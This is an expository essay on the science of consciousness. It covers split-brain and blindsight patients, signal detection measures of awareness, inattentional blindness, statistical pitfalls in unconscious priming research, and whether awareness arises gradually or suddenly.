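The visual experiments concern unreported experiences that would belong to the person herself, but an unreported experience might instead belong to some part of her brain.

From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues studied people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of where they are looking, and it has most of the control over the left hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. When Sperry and Gazzaniga flashed the name of an object on the left, a patient would typically say he had seen nothing,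 then use his left hand to pick out the correct object by touch.

In a later experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right. He pointed to a picture of a shovel with his left hand and a picture of a chicken with his right. When asked why, he said the chicken went with the claw, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Like the people who defended the wrong photograph in the choice blindness experiments, he gave a fluent explanation that left out the real cause, which in his case was the snowy scene that led him to choose the shovel.

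P.S. also had an unusual amount of language in his right hemisphere. When the experimenters asked what job he wanted in a way that only his right hemisphere could understand, he used his left hand to spell "automobile race" in Scrabble letters. Aloud, he said he wanted to be a draughtsman. Sperry believed that the operation had left his patients with two separate streams of consciousness, and the Scrabble answer makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

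Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged the idea that split-brain surgery divides consciousness. They tested two patients who could indicate whether a shape had appeared on either side of the visual field, and roughly where, equally well whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. But the patients couldn't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides were the same. The researchers concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness, so each patient was a single person seeing two fields that he couldn't compare.

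Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that the two hemispheres could have coordinated their answers without sharing an experience. Each hemisphere has some control over both arms, and a slight movement produced by one can cue the other. Michael Corballis and colleagues suggested that connections below the cortex, which the operation leaves intact, could carry crude information about location. I find these replies plausible, since it takes only one bit to convey whether a shape appeared, and more to compare two shapes. But they show only that Pinto's results are compatible with there being two subjects.

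Split-brain patients are not examples of experience without any access. The information about the snowy scene guided a deliberate choice, and the answer in Scrabble letters involved memory, language and a preference. If a second subject exists, it has access to its own information. A workspace theorist could accept a second subject by saying the operation turned one workspace into two. The cases do count against the narrower assumption that nobody experiences what the speaking person can't report.

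### Hidden experience in an ordinary brain

The neuroscientist Semir Zeki believes that something similar happens in everyone. Konstantinos Moutoussis and Zeki (1997) showed people squares that kept changing colour and direction. People matched colours to movements as though they perceived a change of colour nearly a tenth of a second before a change of direction. Since different visual areas handle colour and movement, Zeki inferred that each area produces its own "micro-consciousness", and that these are only later united in one person's experience.

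His experiment doesn't establish this. It shows when colour and movement become usable for a particular judgement, and those times could differ even if only the whole person ever experiences anything. People can also report both, so neither would be hidden from them.

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in *Hidden Qualia* (2017), where he takes seriously the idea that a brain contains experiences its owner can't introspect. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) He argues that a person's reports depend on systems that connect to only part of her brain. If a process outside their reach did involve experience, she would still say that she felt nothing. Her report is therefore poor evidence that the process was unconscious, although we usually draw that conclusion from it.

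Most research assumes that people have unconscious processes. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues, for example, say that a theory of how conscious and unconscious processes differ can't conclude that all neural activity is conscious, because the question already assumes that some processes are unconscious. This is a sensible assumption for a research project, but it can't be used as evidence against Shiller.

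Hidden experience is a coherent idea. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the warmth of tea and the taste of a cake. On this definition, one body could in principle contain several subjects who cooperate so well that they look like one person, although Schwitzgebel and Nelson also argue that the number of subjects isn't always definite.

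The obvious objection to the idea of experience beyond what a person can report and use is that no test could confirm it. If surgeons connected a hidden process to the systems a person uses to report, and she then described an experience, the new connection might have created the experience instead of revealing it. It wouldn't help if she seemed to remember the experience from before the operation. Block recounts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam in which surgeons rejoin a split brain and the patient says that he now remembers seeing something on the left. The memory might be accurate, or his brain might have put it together afterwards from information that nobody had experienced.

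The claim that hidden experience exists may be true even though it can't be tested, but the argument from missing reports gives no reason to believe it. The same argument applies equally well to the liver, which doesn't report anything either. To make hidden experience likely, one would have to show that a process resembles the ones we know people experience. Processes in the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient resemble them closely, since they support memory and choice. The activity in G.K.'s face area resembles them in some ways, and the reflex that sets pupil size hardly resembles them at all.

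"Unaware" can therefore mean that a particular subject has no access to some information, or that nobody experiences it. When D.F. turned her hand to match a slot whose angle she couldn't report, and when people reached for the jumping light, the results supported only the claim about access. Concluding that no experience of the slot's angle occurred anywhere in D.F.'s brain also requires a theory that experience depends on her access, and the evidence for that theory comes from people's reports.

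## Why does the line between aware and unaware move with the way it is measured?

When someone glimpses something faint, they have to decide whether the glimpse counts as seeing it. A cautious person will say no to some glimpses that a bolder person would count, so the answer "not seen" depends on a person's standards as well as on what they experienced. Researchers can instead make people choose between possible answers and check whether they do better than chance, but this usually puts the line between aware and unaware in a different place.

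The psychologists Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle named two such lines in the 1980s. The subjective threshold is the strength of stimulus below which people say they aren't aware of it. The objective threshold is the strength below which they do no better than guessing, and it is usually lower. Suppose a word appears briefly before a pattern covers it. A reader might say she sees nothing if the word lasts less than 50 milliseconds, but still pick it out from two options more often than chance if it lasts at least 30. She would then count as unaware of a 40-millisecond word by the subjective threshold but aware of it by the objective one.

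What people report seeing can conflict with how accurately they identify it, even within a single set of results. In *Can application and transfer of strategy be observed in low visibility condition?*, every volunteer denied having seen any of the hidden stimuli, yet as a group they identified them better than chance.

Each threshold also depends on the researcher's choices. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* (Beauny, de Heering and colleagues, 2020) points out that one experimenter may set the subjective threshold at the strength where people never report seeing anything, and another at the strength where they report it half the time. The objective threshold depends on the number of trials. Someone who guesses the answers to 100 two-way questions will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a person whose true accuracy is 53% looks as if she is guessing. Over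 10,000 questions, a guesser will usually get between 49% and 51% right, and the same person will be clearly above chance.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted in the 1950s from work on radar, distinguishes how well a person can detect a stimulus from how readily she says she saw one. It assumes that every trial produces some evidence in her brain, even when no stimulus appears. The amount varies randomly from trial to trial, but it is higher on average when there is a stimulus. She says "seen" when the evidence exceeds a level called her criterion.

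The hit rate, H, is the proportion of trials with a stimulus on which she says "seen". The false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of trials without a stimulus on which she says it anyway. Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and her criterion, c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. A d′ of zero means she can't tell a stimulus from no stimulus. A c of zero means she favours neither answer, and a positive c means she leans towards "not seen".

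Suppose Ann and Beth watch for a faint flash, and both have a d′ of 1.

| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, c | 0 | 1 |
| Says "seen" when there is a flash (H) | 69% | 31% |
| Says "seen" when there is no flash (F) | 31% | 7% |
| d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1 |
| Picks which of two intervals had the flash | 76% | 76% |

Beth has as much evidence as Ann, but she demands more before reporting a flash, so she reports fewer than half as many. When they have to say which of two intervals contained the flash, each can pick the interval with more evidence without needing a criterion, and both are right about three times in four. Ann and Beth therefore differ in where the subjective line falls but share the same objective line.

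We can't tell from the formulas whether Beth faintly experienced the flashes she denied seeing or didn't experience them at all. Most disputes about unconscious perception stem from this uncertainty. In 1898, the psychologist Boris Sidis showed people letters and figures from too far away to read, and found that they could guess them better than chance. He took this as evidence of a second self that perceives what the waking self can't. Later critics thought people had seen the letters faintly, well enough to guess but not well enough to say they could see them.

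### Blindsight

Blindsight patients, on whom Block based his imaginary "superblindsight" patient, are the most famous people for whom the two thresholds differ. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., who said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field after damage to his right visual cortex. They flashed a light there and asked him to guess where it was. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* recounts that his eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but that he did much better when he reached for it with a finger. He could also tell an X from an O, more accurately when the letters were bigger.

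The most studied patient, G.Y., lost almost all the visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a road accident at age eight. He says he has lost all his vision on the right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some conditions he can nearly always tell which way something on his right is moving.

If G.Y. is unaware of what he discriminates, then information outside awareness can determine a deliberate answer to a question. The experiments with hidden words showed this only weakly. The philosopher Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that G.Y. is aware of what he discriminates. On his account, patients like G.Y. have poor and unusual visual experiences but don't report them because they use a very strict criterion for saying they saw something.

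Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured G.Y.'s criterion, c. It was about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus had appeared, and about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. Suppose a patient has a d′ of 2. With a c of 2, he will report only 16% of the stimuli, and he will hardly ever report one that isn't there. But he will pick the right interval 92% of the time. He will seem blind yet surprisingly good at guessing, even though he relies on the same evidence in both tasks.

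The wording of the instructions matters too. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth showed G.Y. bright white spots and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it for spots on his blind side. When they told him to press it if he was "aware of something", he responded across large parts of the same area. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, later concluded that another patient, G.R., had degraded conscious vision.

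Dehaene and Naccache, among others, point out that blindsight patients rarely act on what is in their blind field unless someone prompts them, which suggests that the information isn't available for general use. Phillips replies that patients with a strict criterion would also rarely act on it. A thirsty person won't reach for a glass of water if she doesn't think there is one, even if she has a faint experience of something there. People are also aware of plenty of things they never act on, such as the hum of a computer fan.

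A similar reply applies to an odd mistake that G.Y. makes. Navindra Persaud and Cowey showed him a striped patch in either the upper or the lower part of his blind field and asked him to name the part where it had *not* appeared. With high-contrast patches, he named the part where it had appeared 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to name that part (64%). They inferred that he wasn't conscious of the patch, because otherwise he would have avoided naming that part. But he may have switched from his usual answer only when he was sure he saw something. With a strict criterion, he would hardly ever have switched.

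Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving, high-contrast ones. They think the best evidence for real blindsight comes from static or slow-moving, low-contrast stimuli. Persaud and colleagues showed G.Y. weaker stimuli on his good side so that he discriminated equally well on both sides, but he reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side.

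Phillips replies that equal scores don't require equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lit lamp. She is as accurate as other drivers but doesn't see the light as they do. G.Y. may likewise get the same score from a more unusual experience that he is less willing to call seeing.

Michel and Lau think that general caution, at least, can't explain the gap. G.Y. was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side as on the good side, but on the blind side he bet less reliably on right answers over wrong ones. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without knowing which answers were right.

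They also distinguish being aware that something appeared from being aware of what it was. A patient might learn that a certain twitch of the eyes means something has appeared. He could then truthfully say he was "aware of something" in Stoerig and Barth's experiment without experiencing its shape or tilt. The patient in Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, is an example. Phillips cites her reports of awareness to support his view, but Michel and Lau note that she reported awareness more than half the time while performing at chance in four of five tasks, so whatever she was aware of didn't help her with those four.

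The most technical dispute is over a mismatch between G.Y.'s results on two kinds of test. Choosing which of two intervals contained a stimulus should be easier than saying whether one appeared, because the person can compare two samples of evidence. The expected advantage is a factor of √2 in d′, a measure of sensitivity. G.Y.'s results fitted this rule for moving stimuli, but for static ones he did better at choosing than the rule predicts. A strict criterion for saying yes can't explain this, since d′ already corrects for it. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found that two monkeys with damage to the visual cortex were also more sensitive when choosing than when saying yes or no, but only for stimuli on the affected side.

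Phillips adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's suggestion that G.Y.'s criterion is unstable. If it is strict on one trial and lax on the next, his yes-or-no answers will follow the evidence less closely and his d′ will look lower than it is. Michel and Lau accept that this may happen, but ask why it would happen only with static stimuli. They suggest that G.Y. has no conscious experience of those stimuli to help him keep his criterion steady. Phillips needs a different explanation, and Michel and Lau consider the ones available to him speculative.

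In *Who's afraid of response bias?*, Peters, Ro and Lau also question whether a criterion always reflects what someone is willing to report. As you read this sentence, cells in your brain that respond to elephants may be firing occasionally, but you don't see a faint elephant. So perception itself may have a criterion that sensory activity must exceed before it produces any experience. Brain damage could leave this criterion too high. The patient would then answer exactly like someone with faint experiences and a strict standard for reporting them, with the same hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F). Peters, Ro and Lau argue that a fixation on avoiding criterion effects can therefore mislead. A measure that removes the criterion may also remove part of the difference between being aware and being unaware.

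Phillips has shown that "I see nothing" is weak evidence that a patient has no visual experience, but not that G.Y. experienced the particular features that G.Y. used in his answers. The difference between 43% and 3% is also hard to explain by caution alone. Degraded conscious vision is probably the better explanation for moving stimuli, but either explanation could be right for faint, static ones.

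### The gorilla

The same question arises for people with healthy brains who miss things in plain view. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count a team's basketball passes in a video. While they counted, someone in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that people missed these events 46% of the time. Workspace theorists cite this effect, called inattentional blindness, as evidence that people aren't aware of what they don't attend to.

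The usual evidence that people were unaware of something is that they say "no" when asked whether they noticed anything unusual. But they can say no for other reasons. They may be unsure what they saw, not consider it unusual, or worry that admitting they saw it will suggest they weren't counting properly.

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five experiments with over 25,000 people to test whether those who say they didn't notice something can still answer questions about it. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people whose answers counted, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. Nartker and colleagues then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. About 64%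 of the 107 answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In a larger version of the experiment, the 204 people who said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance as a group, so the effect didn't come only from people who were unsure when they said no.

Nartker and colleagues also asked some people the usual question when nothing unusual had appeared, which earlier researchers had neglected to do. This gave them a false-alarm rate. In their last experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. About 71% of those who saw this display said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those for whom no shape appeared. The formulas give

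d′ = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0

c = −[0.55 + (−1.45)]/2 = 0.45,

so people leaned towards saying no. Those who denied noticing anything were nevertheless slightly better than chance at naming the shape and its colour, though not at saying which side it had been on. The effects were small. Their d′ was 0.23 for shape and 0.12 for colour, and an unbiased observer with those values would be right about 55% and 52% of the time.

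Since nobody can be surprised by the same line twice, each person contributed only one critical trial. Nartker and colleagues therefore had to pool everyone's answers and treat them as if they came from a single "super subject". A score of 64% could mean that everyone had a little information about the line. It could also mean that 27% of them knew where it was and the other 73% guessed, because

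0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64.

The pooled results can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they don't show that anyone was aware of the line. Nartker and colleagues accept that people may have used unconscious information, as in the traditional account of blindsight. They favour the view that people were partly aware, because they think a deliberate, correct answer about a stimulus is evidence of awareness unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. That is a reasonable starting point, but it can't settle a dispute about whether unconscious information can guide deliberate answers. The experiments do show that a person who says she noticed nothing may still have information about what she missed, so researchers can't treat her answer as proof that she was blind to it.

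### Choosing the unaware people afterwards

Testing everyone's awareness and keeping only the people who score at chance can make an effect look unconscious when it isn't. Researchers have used this method for over a century, on the reasoning that if a hidden stimulus still affects these people, the effect must be unconscious.

Suppose 100 people can all identify a hidden word slightly better than chance, with a true accuracy of 55%. Each takes a 100-question test, and about 18 score 50 or less through bad luck. A researcher who classes these 18 as "unaware" has only selected the unlucky ones, and if the word influences everyone's behaviour, it will influence theirs too. On a second test, their average would rise back to about 55%, an effect called regression to the mean.

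Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, demonstrated the problem by simulating 200 people. Each had an awareness score and a priming score, which measured how much a hidden stimulus affected a later response. The two scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.28). Average priming was about 100 (in milliseconds, say) across the whole group and still 64 among people whose awareness score was zero or less, so a researcher using the standard method would have concluded that these people showed unconscious priming.

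The size of the effect follows from the correlation. If both scores are in standard deviations from the average, the expected priming score is

z(priming) = r × z(awareness).

In Shanks's simulation, someone 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness should be only 0.36 standard deviations below average in priming. A noisier awareness test is likely to lower the correlation between awareness and priming, so the "unaware" people will seem to show more priming and unconscious effects will be easier to find.

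The same thing can happen when researchers select trials instead of people. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains that a person will rate some trials as invisible only because of noise, so the stimuli in the trials rated invisible are on average more visible than the ratings suggest.

Testing the whole group doesn't help much if the test is too weak to detect awareness. Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks combined the results of 67 experiments in which people learned to find a target faster in displays they had seen before. Each time, researchers had concluded that people didn't recognise the repeated displays, because their recognition scores were not significantly above chance. The combined scores were above chance. A typical test would have detected real recognition only about one time in five.

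### What is left of priming

Experiments on masked priming usually compare two tasks. In the direct task, people try to identify a brief stimulus, the prime, which a second stimulus covers up. In the indirect task, they respond to the second stimulus, and researchers check whether the prime speeds them up or slows them down. According to *Number processing outside awareness?*, people typically perform close to chance in the direct task while the prime clearly affects their responses in the indirect one, and researchers infer from this that the brain processes the prime better than the person can consciously perceive it.

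Sascha Meyen and colleagues (2022) showed that this inference is faulty. Suppose people respond 10 milliseconds faster when the prime matches the second stimulus, and their response times have a trial-to-trial standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. With 20 people and 400 trials each, this effect will be highly significant. But someone who tried to work out from a single response time whether the prime had matched would have a d′ of only 10/100, or 0.1, and would be right 52% of the time. If people also get 52% in the direct task, they seem to be guessing, but they are just as sensitive to the prime in that task as in the other. The effect looks clear because response times are averaged over many trials, while identification looks poor because it is reported as the percentage of correct answers. Meyen and colleagues reanalysed 15 influential studies and concluded that many needed a different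 interpretation.

In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid all of these problems. They started from an experiment by Dirk Vorberg and colleagues (2003), in which a small arrow appeared briefly before a larger one covered it. People responded more slowly to the large arrow when the small one had pointed the other way, though they apparently couldn't tell the small arrow's direction.

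The new study had only six participants, but each completed at least 3,360 trials of each task. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues trained them thoroughly in identifying the small arrow and mixed in some easy trials to keep them from giving up. The researchers analysed each person separately instead of choosing a subgroup afterwards, and compared the two tasks directly. They also used Bayesian statistics, which can provide evidence that someone is performing at chance, whereas a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few trials.

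All six people showed similar priming, but their ability to identify the small arrow varied widely. In three of them, the small arrow affected their responses more than their ability to identify it could explain, but only when the gap between the two arrows was short. People became better at identifying it with longer gaps, whereas Vorberg and colleagues had reported chance performance at every gap.

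This is good evidence that unconscious priming happens, if the identification task was at least as good at picking up conscious information as the priming task. It may not have been, because people responded to the large arrow at once but had to wait more than half a second before reporting the direction of the small one, and may have forgotten some of what they had seen. The effect is also modest, since changing how quickly people press a key is a much smaller effect than changing what they decide to do.

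In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau used a different method and found no unconscious perception. Their participants judged the tilt of a hidden pattern in two intervals, only one of which contained a pattern, and then chose which judgement to bet on. Comparing two judgements doesn't require a criterion for saying "seen". If people could perceive tilt without any awareness, they should sometimes have judged it better than chance but been unable to tell which judgement to bet on. Instead, once their judgements were above chance, so were their bets, and Peters and Lau concluded that the subjective and objective thresholds are effectively the same.

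But someone may have noticed a flicker in one of the intervals without noticing its tilt. She would rightly bet on that interval, and might still have judged the tilt unconsciously. Michel raises this kind of objection in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, arguing that evidence that people were aware of something is not evidence that they were aware of the feature the task was about. He and Lau make the same objection to Phillips about blindsight.

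Both results can be right, because Peters and Lau asked for considered judgements, while the arrows affected quick responses that people had practised thousands of times. The jumping light similarly affected how people reached.

Researchers disagree partly about where the burden of proof lies. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that we should assume perception is conscious until there is good evidence that it isn't. A researcher who agrees will count an unclear case as weak awareness, while one who starts from the opposite assumption will count it as unconscious perception. They will draw the line in different places even if they accept the same data.

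### A line that is hard to find

The line between aware and unaware moves whenever researchers change the question, but that doesn't show that there is no real line. Suppose two tennis judges have equally good eyesight. One calls a ball out if she thinks it more likely than not that it was out, and the other only if she is sure. They will disagree about many balls, and like Ann and Beth, they will have the same d′ but different values of c. Yet each ball either touched the line or missed it. The same two people might disagree in the same way about which spectators were bald, and for some spectators there would be no correct answer. Their answers alone wouldn't show whether what they were judging had a sharp boundary.

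Nartker and colleagues take their results to support the view that awareness comes in degrees, and they think continuous measures such as d′ describe it better than a division into those who saw and those who didn't. But a continuous measure can also describe something with a sharp boundary. Suppose a person becomes aware of a light exactly when activity in some part of her brain exceeds 10 units, and this activity varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. She will be aware of a light that produces 9.5 units on average on 31% of trials, one that produces 10 units on 50%, and one that produces 10.5 units on 69%. The percentage rises smoothly with the average activity, even though on each trial she is either aware of the light or not.

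Measurement can also make a gradual change look sudden. A person who has to answer yes or no will divide her experiences into two groups even if they vary by degree. Jonkisz (2015), in *Consciousness*, adds that a test based on reports can detect awareness only once a person can report it. If awareness builds up before then, it will seem to begin later and more abruptly than it did.

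## Does information enter awareness gradually, suddenly, or at no definite moment?

Suppose a digit appears on a screen for 16 milliseconds, and a moment later letters appear around the same spot. Even when the timing is the same, a person sometimes sees the digit and sometimes sees only the letters. When she does see the digit, her awareness of it may have grown gradually or begun all at once. Some philosophers think there is no exact moment at which she became aware of it. Her report comes too late to show which view is right, so researchers have studied what the brain does in the half-second after the digit appears.

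### Ignition

Workspace theorists think information enters awareness suddenly. On their account, signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex within about 100 milliseconds and spread forward through areas that analyse the digit's shape and meaning. Up to this point, brain activity is much the same whether or not the person will see the digit. If the signal is still strong when it reaches the prefrontal and parietal areas, and nothing else occupies the workspace, these areas send signals back to the earlier areas and strengthen the activity there. By about 300 milliseconds, activity is rising across much of the brain, including the visual areas where it began. A weaker signal isn't strengthened in this way, and it fades.

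Feedback like this can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose activity halves at every step, but feedback adds 5 units if the activity was above 4 before halving. Activity that starts at 4.1 rises to 7.05, 8.5 and 9.3 and settles at 10, while activity that starts at 3.9 drops to 1.95, 0.98 and 0.49 and continues toward zero. These numbers are invented, but simulations of the workspace behave in much the same way. Researchers call the split between the two outcomes a bifurcation.

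In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004), Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene looked for a sharp split between seen and unseen in people's reports. They used the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream. The second target was a word, and participants moved a cursor along a continuous scale to show how visible it had been. They mostly put the cursor near one end or the other. People missed more words during the blink, but they identified the words they did see just as accurately as words that appeared outside it.

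In a follow-up with Sylvain Baillet, Sergent and Dehaene recorded electrical activity over the scalp during the same kind of task. Slides from a course by Dehaene (2026) show that the brain's responses at 96 and 180 milliseconds were identical for seen and missed words. The responses diverged at around 270 milliseconds, and the large positive waves that followed appeared only when people saw the word. These waves belong to the P3 (or P300), a response that typically follows a stimulus a person is looking out for.

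The digit example comes from Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*. They varied the time between the start of the digit and the start of the letters from 16 to 100 milliseconds. People gave a visibility rating above a quarter of the scale on 0.3% of trials with no digit and 97.4% of trials at the longest delay. At the delays in between, ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and most of the change from "not seen" to "seen" happened between 33 and 66 milliseconds.

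Del Cul and colleagues then looked for brain responses that changed in the same way. Some of the earliest responses hardly depended on the delay. The N2 grew as the delay increased, but only the P3 jumped between 33 and 66 milliseconds. When they compared seen and unseen digits at a 50-millisecond delay, again only the P3 clearly differed.

But at the 50-millisecond delay, even digits that people said they hadn't seen produced a small late response, larger than the response to the letters alone, so the P3 was not simply on or off. Workspace theorists can call this a signal that travelled far without causing ignition. Someone who thinks awareness comes in degrees could equally say that people were slightly aware of those digits.

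In *The threshold for conscious report* (2018), van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues recorded activity inside the brains of monkeys trained to report whether a faint image had appeared. When a monkey reported the image, activity in its frontal cortex was strong and lasted after the image had gone. When the monkey didn't report it, the activity was weaker and soon decayed. The recordings suggest that the signal could fail at several stages between the visual cortex and the frontal cortex. The state of the monkey's brain before the image appeared also affected how sensitive the monkey was and how ready it was to report something. The final result could therefore be all-or-none even if the signal weakens by varying amounts at earlier stages.

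### Why variability matters

A jump in average brain activity between quiet and loud sounds doesn't prove that there is a switch, because the brain's response might simply rise steeply over a certain range of loudness. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) realised that a switch and a steep rise would differ in how much activity varies from trial to trial.

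Suppose a brain has a low state, with average activity of 0, and a high state, with average activity of 4. Activity in each state varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If a sound triggers the high state with probability p, the average is 4p and the standard deviation is

√(1 + 16p(1 − p)).

This is greatest when p is a half, because the trials are then an even mixture of the two states. In a brain with no switch, the average could rise in exactly the same way while the standard deviation stayed at 1:

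| Sound | Chance of high state, p | Average activity in either brain | Standard deviation without a switch | Standard deviation with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5% | 0.2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| At the threshold | 50% | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Loud | 95% | 3.8 | 1 | 1.3 |

Sergent and colleagues played vowels to 20 people at five volumes against a background of steady noise. The listeners said which vowel they had heard and how audible it was. At the threshold, their audibility ratings varied most and clustered around two values. In the first fifth of a second, brain activity rose steeply with volume, but its variability did not peak at the threshold until after about 250 milliseconds.

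They also fitted two models to the activity on individual trials, one with a switch and one without. The model without a switch fitted better until 250 milliseconds, and the model with a switch fitted better for most of the time from then until about 700 milliseconds. They could predict from this later activity whether a listener would report hearing a sound, even though they built the model without the listeners' answers. Given one sound that a listener heard and one that she missed, the prediction would rank the heard sound higher more than three times in four.

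This is the best evidence that something in the brain changes suddenly when a person hears a faint sound. It is weaker evidence that the person's experience changes suddenly, because the early brain activity, which showed no sudden change, might already have involved some experience. Sergent and colleagues call that activity "preconscious", but this is an interpretation based on workspace theory.

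### Brief glimpses

Other researchers find that awareness looks much more gradual when people rate it on a different scale. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard (2004) developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale from people's own descriptions of briefly flashed figures. Its four ratings are no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience, and a clear experience. A "brief glimpse" means the person feels something appeared but can't say anything about what it was.

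Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, compared different scales to challenge the attentional blink result. The worry is that people given a long scale labelled only at the ends will tend to use the ends. According to Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017), in *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness*, most experiments with the four-point scale find that people use every rating, that they are more accurate with each step up the scale, and that their ratings rise smoothly as the stimulus gets stronger.

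The neuroscientist Sid Kouider thinks these results are compatible with sudden awareness. On his partial awareness hypothesis, the brain represents a word at several levels, such as its lines, letters and meaning, and a person is either fully aware of a given level or not aware of it at all. Awareness looks gradual, on this view, because she can be aware of some levels without the others. If she sees the letters G and N in "GREEN" but nothing in between, she may call this a brief glimpse. She will also do better than chance when asked what the word was, since G and N rule out "BLUE". Kouider and Emmanuel Dupoux (2004) found that people who saw only some of a word's letters sometimes filled in the rest and reacted as though they had read the whole word.

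Del Pin, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures that influence perception*, tried to test this with a shape that people shouldn't be able to see from fragments alone. When three discs have wedges cut out and the gaps face inwards, people see a triangle whose sides aren't there. Its sloping sides make the upper of two equal lines inside it look longer. Del Pin and colleagues flashed the lines and discs together, sometimes turning the discs so that no triangle appeared. Participants said which line was longer and rated how clearly they saw the lines. If people need to see all three discs to see the triangle, partial awareness predicts that a glimpse of one or two fragments won't produce the illusion.

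In their first main experiment, with 16 people, the results were:

| Rating | Correct when the lines differed and there was no triangle | How much the triangle multiplied the odds of choosing the upper of two equal lines |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 48% | 1.0 |
| Weak experience | 71% | 1.8 |
| Almost clear experience | 93% | 11.2 |
| Clear experience | 97% | 4.4 |

If someone would otherwise choose the upper line half the time, multiplying the odds by 1.8 means she will choose it about 65% of the time. So the triangle affected people's answers even when they reported only a weak experience. Del Pin and colleagues took this to mean that people can experience a whole figure faintly. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on whether the illusion requires all the parts, which researchers dispute. Another problem is that they asked people to rate the lines and told them they could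 ignore the discs. A person who saw the lines weakly may have seen the triangle well on some of those trials, and averaging across trials would then make a sudden effect look like a weak one.

Brain recordings also contain a response that looks more gradual than the P3. About 200 milliseconds after an image appears, the voltage at the back of the head is usually more negative when people are aware of the image than when they miss it. This difference is called the visual awareness negativity. Lau Andersen and colleagues (2016) used magnetic recordings to try to predict people's ratings on the four-point scale. Activity in the visual areas before 300 milliseconds best distinguished one rating from the next. People who place experience in the visual areas, such as Lamme, can take this as a sign that experience begins early and grows by degrees. Workspace theorists can reply that the early activity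 reflects how good the signal is, which affects both the chance of ignition and the clarity of what enters the workspace.

### Colours and meanings

The conflicting results may partly reflect what people have to judge. Bert Windey, Wim Gevers and Axel Cleeremans (2013) flashed coloured digits and asked people to judge either the colour or the number. Visibility ratings rose with display time, more gradually when people judged the colour and more abruptly when they judged the number. Both tasks used the same stimuli, so the difference must have come from the task.

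Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, proposed that simple features enter awareness gradually while meanings enter it suddenly. For example, a patch can look slightly red, but no meaning is halfway between "three" and "seven". The proposal makes sense of much of the evidence, since Sergent and Dehaene used words and Del Cul and colleagues used digits.

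However, a follow-up to the vowel experiment does not fit this proposal well. Sergent and colleagues had five more people listen for high and low tones, which are among the simplest sounds, and again found the pattern of variability that suggests a switch. Five people are too few to refute the proposal, but the result is a reason to doubt that the type of content explains everything.

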